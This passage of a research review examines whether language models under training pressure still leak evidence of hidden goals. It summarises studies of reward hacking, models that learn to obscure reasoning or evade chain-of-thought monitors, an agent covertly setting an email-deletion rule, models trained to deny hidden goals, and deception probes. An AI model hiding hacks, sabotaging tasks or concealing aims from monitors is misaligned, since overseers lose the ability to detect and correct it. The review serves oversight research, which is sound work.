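Greater ability may therefore reduce careless disclosure without stopping the subtler leak. This conclusion is tentative because the comparisons cover few model families, and models of different sizes may also differ in their training. A more capable model might also learn to anticipate what an observer could infer, as the Gemini agent did when it chose general help.

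Fairoze and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its stages of training. After the model's initial training on text, their program was left with 2.91 bits of uncertainty about a secret two-digit number. After the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, only 1.37 bits remained. Those later stages, which did not penalize leaking, made the model more useful and its secrets easier to recover.

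## Does the leak survive when a language model is trained to conceal?

The models in the last section were told to keep a secret but were not trained to avoid leaking it. Training can discourage leaks by lowering a model's reward whenever it reveals something about the secret.

A language model can leak information through three channels: its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer), its actions (its answers and its use of software tools), and its activations (the internal numbers from which it produces each word). Training usually puts pressure on only one of these channels, so information that disappears from one may still be readable in another.

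### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Most of the evidence about reasoning concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing its task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program may rewrite the tests that check it. Models often describe such plans openly before carrying them out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning, caught hacks on coding tasks very reliably.

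Baker's team also tried penalizing the bad thoughts the monitor found. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that such a penalty can fail to stop the hacking and instead lead the model to obscure its reasoning. The leak in the reasoning then shrinks, but anyone who inspects the program can still find the hack.

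Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar case. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end, so the model still disclosed 63.6% of them. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

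The report also found a larger fall, of 61%, in how often hacking-related terms appeared. The model may mostly have written less about each hack, since the number of hacks it disclosed may have fallen much less. Features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number disclosed would then have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number of silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46.

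These figures cover only the start and end of the run, so they don't show whether disclosure had levelled off. Under the replicator equation with a constant penalty, the ratio of disclosed to silent hacks would fall by the same factor in every equal stretch of training. The model would then disclose 28% of its hacks after a run twice as long and 8% after one three times as long. Disclosure might equally have stopped falling at 63.6% because the model needed to write about the hacks it still disclosed to carry them out.

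The fading-pressure model does not apply directly here. Robots became less attracted to blue light as it became less informative, but an automatic grader can penalize each mention of a hack just as heavily when mentions become rare. If a leak persists under such a grader, the more likely reasons are that too few mentions now appear during training to be penalized, or that writing the plan down helps the model enough to outweigh the penalty.

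### A model that hid nearly every hack

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a leak that almost closed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version that often failed hidden tests without revealing this in its reasoning. It hacked on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those hacks, a lower rate than the 2.9% for honest attempts.

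If half of the attempts were hacks, the monitor's verdict would provide about 0.002 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether an attempt was a hack. The reasoning itself may have contained more. The monitor was frozen during this test, and a monitor trained on the model's new way of writing might have picked up clues that this one missed.

The researchers then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative, using the mutual information I(O; Z | X) between the reasoning Z and the output O for a given prompt X. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. A piece of reasoning gets a high reward if it makes its own output much more probable than the other pieces do. The method uses no monitor or hacking labels, so it does not teach the model what a particular monitor detects. A second term in the objective limits how much the outputs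 that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, to discourage the model from developing a private code.

| | After training to evade the monitor | After training for informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the model hacked | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Problems that the model really solved | 11.2% | 48.6% |

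By the same calculation as before, the monitor's verdict now carried about 0.14 bits of information, so the loss was reversible, at least for a developer who could keep training the model. The second round of training changed the model's behaviour as well as its honesty. The model largely stopped hacking, and hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%.

### Pressure that nobody intended

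Developers can put pressure on a model's reasoning by mistake. OpenAI discovered that during some of its training, the graders scoring its models' work could also see the models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

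OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Its general score for how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant throughout the affected training. When it retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the score again showed no effect.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, but points out that an average can miss the leak that matters most. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about one in 67,000 attempts overall, and the grader marks it down each time. Training might eliminate those mentions without changing the rest of the reasoning or the general score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of other concerning things.

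A small training run would hardly ever sample such a mention, but ten million attempts would include about 150 of them. How quickly training removes a rare disclosure therefore depends on both its rarity and the size of the run, and the companies do not publish the size of their runs.

Pressure can also come from training for something else. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, predicts that reasoning will become less readable over time, partly because developers penalize length to save computation. Anwar and colleagues tested such a penalty on GPT-OSS-120B, without rewarding the model for hiding anything. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for whether it was complete and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

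Even training a model only to change the style of its reasoning can make concealment easier. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to 15,000 mathematics problems and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the reasoning in the voices of different characters. They then trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten versions, which contained no hidden goals and no attempts to evade a monitor.

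They then gave the model a hidden side task to complete alongside its main one, such as a small piece of covert coding during a mathematics problem. They scored a monitor by multiplying the share of completed side tasks it caught by the share of ordinary runs it correctly left alone. The score was 0.94 for the original model, 0.68 for the retrained one, and 0.22 for the retrained one when it was told to hide its reasoning about the side task. If the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed at the 5% they had set, it caught about 99%, 72% and 23% of the side tasks respectively.

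The original model's reasoning changed relatively little when it received the same instruction. The training had therefore given the model better control over what it wrote, which it could now use to hide when instructed to. When the prompt instead told the retrained model to reason openly about any hidden task, its reasoning generally became more revealing, and in one set of tests it became more revealing than the original model's.

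### When does a model have to write its reasoning down?

The robots could switch off their lights and still feed, but Strouse's Alice could not reach the correct corner without eventually turning towards it. Reasoning that a model needs for its task could be a leak like Alice's. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only by writing it out. If a hidden plan requires such reasoning, the model must either write the plan down or give it up.

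Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. Bürger and colleagues report that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in Emmons's experiments on tasks that required written reasoning. Emmons's team argued that earlier failures had occurred on easier tasks, where the model could work out its answer internally and then write a justification for it.

Yong and colleagues' results partly support this. On their measure, the retrained model scored 0.16 below the original when it could solve a hidden physics problem without written reasoning, but only 0.07 below when it needed written reasoning. Difficult programming problems from the Codeforces competition site remained easy to detect as side tasks, even after the model was told to hide them.

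Longer tasks also left more evidence. The researchers gave a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, the same style training and tested it as an agent that used software over many steps. When the agent was not told to hide its side tasks, the monitor detected nearly all of them in the longest runs. In one shorter run, the agent set up a covert rule for deleting emails while discussing only its main task in its reasoning. Someone watching its actions could still have seen the rule.

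But a task can require written reasoning without forcing the model to write about what an observer wants to know. Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They used only cases that the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning first. They then removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model was right, using up to 2,000 samples for each version of a case.

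If the model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, then at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of its correct answers depend on that fact. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note querying the use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either fact as a reason.

The model might have reasoned about everything else first and added the fact only at the end. To check, the researchers inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Both facts had therefore influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, although the model did not cite them there as reasons.

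The researchers suggest that a model will have to reveal something only if it must spend many consecutive steps working on it. A plan to break into a computer might require that, but a slight preference for one company's products could tilt many small judgements without a separate calculation. The models they tested were under no pressure to conceal anything. The largest had 31 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

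The leak may also shrink as models improve. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year. Later models may be able to work out internally a plan that today's models must write out. The leak would then close even without pressure to conceal, because the task would no longer require written reasoning.

### Models trained to deny a hidden goal

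In an auditing experiment, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal try to find it. In an early version in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its graders and to conceal this goal. Three of four human teams discovered it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it.

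At first, many models readily confessed when questioned. The researchers collected prompts that had produced confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove anything revealing. They trained some of the audited models to imitate the rewritten replies, and others with a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions. Both kinds of training reduced confessions, KTO more than imitation.

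The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that had the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
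| A helper model that had the target write what a user might say | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools took the model out of the situation in which it had learned to deny its behaviour. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to write a user's message, these models wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. It rarely found the behaviour by chatting alone.

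Audit success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time against models that had learned from documents and then imitated the rewritten replies. The rate was 22.2% against models that had learned from example conversations and then received KTO training, and there no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The text-continuation tool had worked so well partly because it resembled the documents some models had learned from, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would reveal a goal that a model acquired in some other way.

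Some goals remained easy to find even after the model was trained to deny them, because acting on them revealed them in ordinary conversation. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. It also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. But the model that flattered only one company's staff could keep quiet about this when talking to anyone else.

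The low success rate against the most heavily trained models does not show that little information remained. Haiku 4.5 was a modest investigator by the standards of late 2026, and it often used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, Haiku never tried that version. In other cases it had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. But it was allowed ten guesses per audit, which made success easier than a single guess would have.

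*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found hidden behaviours by retraining a limited number of the model's parameters. It first screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, for the behaviours they were supposed to have. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. The other six suggest that an audit of such a model may fail to find a behaviour because the model shows very little of it.

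### What detectors can read from activations

A probe is a small program that learns to classify a model's activations from labelled examples. To detect deception, researchers record activations while the model lies and while it tells the truth, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. They often measure its success by the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

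Simple probes have done well on models with implanted deception. According to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues achieved an AUC above 99% on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance to build their probes.

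Larger models may be easier to read with probes. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% of the time on versions of those larger models trained to reason. Depending on the model, the researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate patterns of activation that distinguished the two kinds of argument, so erasing one pattern would leave others for a probe to use.

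*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had it, so its denials were lies and the other's were true. The researchers removed the reasoning, so the visible text was the same for both models and could not show which was lying. Their best probe, which read activations at many layers and words together, separated the two with an AUC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If half the denials were lies, the probe's verdict would give about 0.74 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether a denial was a lie.

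An earlier study by Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded with a more powerful probe and a training set of 163,016 conversations, mostly from simpler and rather artificial situations. The information was therefore present in the earlier study, but its probes were too limited to find it. The new probes were also slightly better at spotting sabotage in simulated jobs than monitors that read an agent's actions, with an AUC of 98.7% against 97.7%.

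None of these models had learned to evade a probe. Their activations were under no direct pressure, so the models resemble robots whose lights other robots could not see. Wong and colleagues confirmed that training a model against a detector can defeat the detector.

### Does any study show a plateau?

To show that a leak has stopped shrinking, researchers need to keep up the pressure and measure the leak repeatedly. Mitri and colleagues could do this for 500 generations of robots. The studies of language models have far fewer measurements:

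| Study | What was under pressure | Measured | Still readable at the last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reasoning | At the start and end of one small run | 63.6% of hacks mentioned |
| Anwar and colleagues, evading a monitor | Reasoning | At a stage chosen for good concealment | 1.4% of hacks flagged |
| Anwar and colleagues, shorter reasoning | Length of reasoning | After 0, 100 and 200 steps | Score of 3.48 out of 4 |
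| Yong and colleagues | Style of reasoning | Before and after training | 0.68, or 0.22 with an instruction to hide |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Answers about the hidden behaviour | After training | 22% to 51% of audits successful, by type of training |

None of these results shows a plateau. The version that Anwar and colleagues selected for its concealment shows how far a leak can close, but not whether it would have stayed closed or closed further. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 Thinking was level, but it had not fallen first, and a level score under very weak pressure doesn't show that a leak resists strong pressure.

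The experiment with shorter reasoning comes closest because it has three measurements. On each of three sets of questions, the score fell 21–23% less in the second 100 steps than in the first. If the decline kept slowing at that rate, the score on the science questions would level off at about 3.0. But a logarithmic decline, which never levels off, fits the same three points equally well. Also, the training penalized length, so even a true floor would reflect how much reasoning the model needed to write, not how well it could hide a secret.

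Wong and colleagues trained their models until the rate of hacking converged, for up to 400 steps and with ten runs in each condition. The leak could still have been shrinking at that point, because a model can keep changing how it presents its hacks after its rate of hacking has levelled off.

A better test would train a model under constant pressure for much longer and measure the leak at regular intervals, retraining the observer each time. It would also start some runs from a model that already revealed almost nothing, to see whether ordinary training brought the leak back. The training that Anwar and colleagues used to restore disclosure does not answer this question because it rewarded the model for being informative.

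Researchers would also need to measure the pressure to conceal, as Mitri and colleagues tried to do for the robots. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that measures how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more or less common. Applied to disclosure, it could show whether training was still selecting against a leak that had stopped shrinking.

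## Could an observer rely on the leak to detect a hidden intention?

Even if a longer training experiment found a leak that lasted, the leak may be too weak for an observer to judge whether a particular agent has a hidden aim. It may also start to close once the observer acts on it.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a shopping assistant with a secret preference for one company names that company first in 55% of its answers, while an assistant without the preference does so in 45%. Each answer that names the company first raises the odds that the assistant has the preference by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, and each answer that doesn't lowers them by the same factor. To get from even odds to 1,000 to 1, an observer needs to see about 34 more answers that name the company first than answers that don't. An assistant with the preference gives only 10 more per 100 answers on average, so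 this takes about 340 answers.

If the two rates are p and 1 − p, the average number of independent observations needed for odds of K to 1 is

log K / [(2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p))]

For odds of 1,000 to 1, this gives:

| Rate with the hidden aim | Rate without it | Observations needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 85 |
| 55% | 45% | 340 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 1,380 |
| 51% | 49% | 8,630 |

Halving the gap between the rates means the observer needs about four times as many answers. The starting odds matter less. If only 1% of assistants have the preference, the observer needs about 570 answers instead of 340.

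A popular model produces that many answers in seconds, but a faint leak may still not be enough, because the answers all come from the same network and so are not independent. A model may favour a company because its training text happened to praise that company, and this habit will affect every answer it gives.

Suppose the rates of models with the preference follow a bell curve around 55%, and those of models without it a bell curve around 45%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With enough answers, an observer can learn that one model's rate is exactly 55%. But that rate is only 7.4 times as likely for a model with the preference as for one without it, and more answers of the same kind cannot raise that ratio. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the ratio is 1.6.

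To learn more, the observer needs other kinds of behaviour that the aim also affects but that otherwise vary independently. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about four such behaviours would give odds of 1,000 to 1 on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the observer would need about 14. Comparing the model with a copy that lacks the aim would also help, as the control sessions did in the tests of browsing agents. Developers rarely have such a copy, but a version saved earlier in training might work.

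An observer who checks 1,000 kinds of behaviour for signs of a hidden aim should expect about one to look like a 1-in-1,000 coincidence, even if the model has no such aim. Anthropic gives a related warning about its own audits, which searched for interesting failures and often used details tailored to the models under test. Its estimates of failure rates are therefore rough, and differences between models may partly reflect how well the search suited each one.

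### When most alarms are false

Now suppose that 1% of models have a hidden aim, and that a test raises an alarm for 60% of them and for 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the aim | 60 | 40 |
| Models without it | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or 11%, are correct. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too, since it lowers the probability of a hidden intention only from 1% to 0.4%.

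A second test with the same error rates would raise the 11% to 59% if both tests gave an alarm and their errors were unrelated. If the second test always made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 11%. The starting figure of 1% is also a guess, because a developer that releases a few models a year has no way to measure how many have hidden aims.

Whether 11% is good enough depends on what the observer does next. It would rarely justify discarding an expensive model, but it could justify a closer look. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful for flagging suspicious actions if the model can easily try again.

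An observer who knows only the average leak rate can also misjudge a single agent. If every agent leaks on 12% of occasions, watching any one of them 50 times will almost certainly reveal a leak. If 12% of agents always leak and the rest never do, the average is the same, but no amount of watching will expose the other 88%. The robots were closer to the second pattern, since most of them never lit up near the food.

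### Where would the known cases come from?

An observer can learn rates like 60% and 5% only from agents whose aims are known. Researchers studying song sparrows could wait to see which birds attacked. With AI systems, it's often unclear what evidence would show what the system was aiming to do.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this lack of clear examples is the main obstacle to progress. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on an expectation of what the opponent will believe. A detector that works on AI behavior like the insect's or the opossum's may not work on strategic deception like the poker player's.

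One of Smith and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to tell a plan from a habit. In an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say that only further experiments could settle it.

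Researchers can plant a hidden aim through training, but this creates similar doubts. The model may only have learned a fixed response to a trigger, or it may be playing a role. If the researchers also train it never to admit the aim, they lose the easiest way to confirm that it has one. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that also affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice. The researchers would then have to trust the change in advice, which is itself a leak, to test whether they can read another leak.

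When a model writes down a plan to deceive, its written reasoning can be used to label the case as deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases might be recognizing words about deception, and would then miss a model that didn't write its plan down.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on serious ones, and that a developer would need such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a detector. In January 2026, Anthropic described a step toward such a check. It had trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, to see whether its audits would catch them. These models were overt saboteurs, so they are a better test of whether an audit notices sabotage than of whether it can find a well-hidden intention.

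### Acting on a leak restores the pressure

An observer who only watches gives an agent no reason to change. If the observer uses the leak to decide which agents to retrain, restrict or discard, agents that leak less will do better.

Relying on a leak is especially risky if it has lasted because receivers stopped responding to it. In the fading-pressure model, restoring receivers' full attention shrank the leak from 10% to 1%, so such a leak is largest when nobody is using it. A leak that the agent needs for its task should survive better, though the agent may still delay it or move it somewhere the observer isn't looking.

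At a hybrid equilibrium, the signal stays informative partly because receivers don't respond to every signal. Parents in the begging example answered only a third of signals, and if they had answered them all, every healthy child would have begged. This suggests that an observer might keep a leak informative by limiting its response to it.

### Staying honest with an observer who only half believes you

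In *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, Falco (2026) works out when such restraint succeeds. The model was designed for teams whose members can't talk to one another, such as hunters who must infer each other's positions from how their prey moves, but the part described here also applies to a single observer.

The observer wants its action to match a hidden quantity as closely as possible, and its loss is the square of the error. It has a noisy private reading of the quantity. An opponent knows the exact value and makes a visible move, which the observer can treat as a report. The opponent does best at its own task when its move reflects the true value, but it also gains when the observer makes a mistake. An animal running from hunters is in the opponent's position if the best escape route depends on where the hunters are, but taking that route reveals their positions.

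Let ρ be the opponent's gain from misleading a fully trusting observer, divided by the harm the same lie does to the opponent's own task. Suppose ρ is 4, so the gain is four times the harm. The observer announces in advance that it will take a weighted average, with weight c on the opponent's report and 1 − c on its own reading.

If the opponent misreports by an amount e, the observer's action moves by c·e, which adds c²e² to the observer's loss. In units of the harm to its own task, the opponent gains ρc²e² and loses e². It therefore has no reason to lie as long as

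ρc² ≤ 1, or c ≤ 1/√ρ

When ρ is 4, the observer's trust can be at most one half. At that level the report is accurate, and the only error comes from the private reading, which has a weight of one half. If that reading has a precision of 1, and so a variance of 1, the observer's expected loss is (1/2)² × 1 = 0.25.

Precision is one divided by the variance. If the hidden quantity has a prior precision of 0.5, so that its variance before any reading is 2, the possible outcomes compare as follows:

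| Situation | Observer's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The observer commits to half-trust and the opponent tells the truth | 0.25 |
| The opponent conceals as well as it can | 0.50 |
| The observer sees no report | 0.67 |

When the opponent conceals, it does best by shrinking its report towards the average and adding noise. The observer still learns something, because hiding everything would harm the opponent's task too much. The same loss of 0.50 arises at an equilibrium where neither side can make a promise. The observer halves its loss by promising to use only half of what it learns.

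The promise is hard to keep because, once the opponent has told the truth, the observer could reduce its loss to zero by trusting the report completely. An opponent that expected this would lie, and the observer would lose the benefit.

At exactly half-trust, the opponent is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so Falco recommends trusting it slightly less. With a weight of 0.45, the observer's loss rises to 0.30, but the opponent strictly prefers the truth, as it would for any ρ below about 4.9. Above that, the more the opponent exaggerates, the more it gains, so underestimating its hostility can be disastrous.

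The same idea works for a yes-or-no question. Suppose an opponent reports the result of a coin toss and values telling the truth half as much as preventing a correct guess. An observer who follows the report half the time and guesses at random the other half gives the opponent no reason to lie, and is right 75% of the time.

### How far does this apply to AI systems?

The biggest difficulty in using Falco's model to find a hidden intention is that the observer has to know the stakes, or at least a reliable upper limit on ρ. In Falco's game, the observer knows what the opponent wants and uses that knowledge to learn some other fact. An observer looking for a hidden intention doesn't know what the agent wants, so it cannot work out how much trust is safe.

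The opponent also has to know about the observer's promise before acting and find it credible. A developer that found signs of a dangerous aim would have strong reasons to break a promise of restraint, and a capable model might predict this. A model in training may not consider promises at all. It adjusts to the rewards it receives, so a promise would matter only if it changed those rewards.

Finally, the opponent must have a task of its own that concealment would harm, and the right move must depend on the facts. The robots could switch off their lights without harming their foraging, so partly trusting the lights would not have kept them honest signals. A model whose hidden aim doesn't affect its assigned work could conceal that aim just as easily.

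Falco has not yet tested the theory on people. In a proposed experiment, one player would report a coin toss to three others, who would then guess the result. The reporter would earn 6 points for telling the truth and lose 5 for each correct guess. The reporter should tell the truth if only one guesser always follows the report, but lie if two or three do.

### Keeping detectors out of training

AI developers can practise a simpler kind of restraint by using a detector to evaluate a model but not to train it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues for a strict rule that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method they use to find out how the model reached it, because otherwise the model will learn to defeat that method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less strict. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*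 (2026) recommends that developers, all else being equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", and treats monitoring as one layer of protection among several.

MacDermott (2025) illustrates the argument with numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose a developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

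If the developer trains the model to pass, misaligned models will probably acquire that small change, and the chance that a model that passes is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones pass out of every 100.

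The method is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six attempts on average. It also depends on a good test and a reasonable supply of aligned models. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. But he adds that a few decent, independent tests together could be as good as one very good test. Passing five independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to 24%.

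### Selecting models is also a form of pressure

Discarding models that fail a test selects for models that pass it, for whatever reason they pass. Suppose every method on the developer's list produces a misaligned model and the test misses 10% of such models. After seven attempts, there is a better than even chance that at least one has passed.

Repeated failures should lower the developer's confidence in the model that finally passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, notes that training attempts are not independent, because they come from the same research community and often differ only in details. Suppose it is equally likely that 19% of the methods work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, the chance is only about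 25%, because the failures suggest that few methods work.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy with this kind of repetition. The developer audits a model at several points in training, and if it finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, returns to an earlier version and trains again. The essay concedes that each round applies "a bit of selection pressure" against the audits. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three tests.

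Adding independent tests makes it much less likely that a misaligned model will pass them all. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and two independent tests each miss 10% of such models, there is an even chance that one will pass both within 69 attempts. With six such tests, the chance after 1,000 attempts is only 0.1%. Real tests may fail together, though, especially if they all depend on the same written reasoning or were developed on the same planted cases. The essay recommends adding new tests late in the process, so that earlier rounds can't have selected for models that evade them.

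Selection among finished models is still much weaker than training. Keeping the 18% of models that pass a test supplies at most 2.5 bits of selection, which means it narrows the possibilities by a factor of about 5.6. The robots were selected 500 times, with the top fifth kept each time, which adds up to as much as 1,160 bits. Their selection accumulated because each generation descended from the survivors of the last. Nothing accumulates if a developer starts afresh after each failure, but developers usually build new training methods on those that worked before.

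*Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes one way this could happen, which it calls evolutionary pressure. Developers may use a model's reasoning to find reward hacks and then fix the tasks that allowed them. They don't penalise any model for what it wrote, but over many training runs they remove the hacks that appear in the reasoning and leave those that don't. The paper also recommends that developers consider how readable a model's reasoning is when deciding whether to deploy the model, and go back to an earlier version if the reasoning has become harder to read. That would select for the leak, provided the measure of readability is hard to fool.

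Selection by test score can also produce real improvement. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents invent methods for reducing deception in a small language model and judged the methods by safety benchmarks. The best method also made the model safer in a separate audit that used longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, so its gains were not limited to the benchmarks. But the experiment dealt with a well-understood failure in small models and doesn't show what would happen with a model that was actively hiding something.

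### Should some detectors be used in training after all?

Critics of the strict rule argue that it gives up a useful way to make models better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* puts the trade-off in a formula:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test tends to lower the ratio of pass rates, but it may raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made it worthless, the ratio would fall to 1, and the developer would get better than even odds only if training also produced aligned models more than half the time. The reply argues that this is possible if early training can instil good values before a model can fake them.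 It also suggests using good tests on trial runs to find out which training methods to abandon.

In *Intentional design* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding the inside of models, criticizes the usual cycle of training, evaluating and adjusting as expensive "guess-and-check". It wants developers to be able to steer a model during training instead.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes training with some detectors and reserving others for evaluation. It favours interventions that teach good behaviour over those that simply penalise bad behaviour. If a monitor finds a hack, for instance, the developer could identify the general principle the model broke and train the model to follow it. If a model appears to be scheming against its developers, the post says they should probably not deploy it at all.

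Whether it helps to keep some detectors out of training depends on whether they fail in different cases from the detectors used in training. If a model that learns to evade one probe also evades all the others, holding some back achieves little. Researchers could test for this by training a model with a planted aim against one detector and checking how much worse the others become at detecting that aim.

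A developer may fail to keep a detector out of training even when it intends to. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. A technical error later exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. Anthropic noticed that error, but a larger one, which also affected Mythos, went undetected for a long time.
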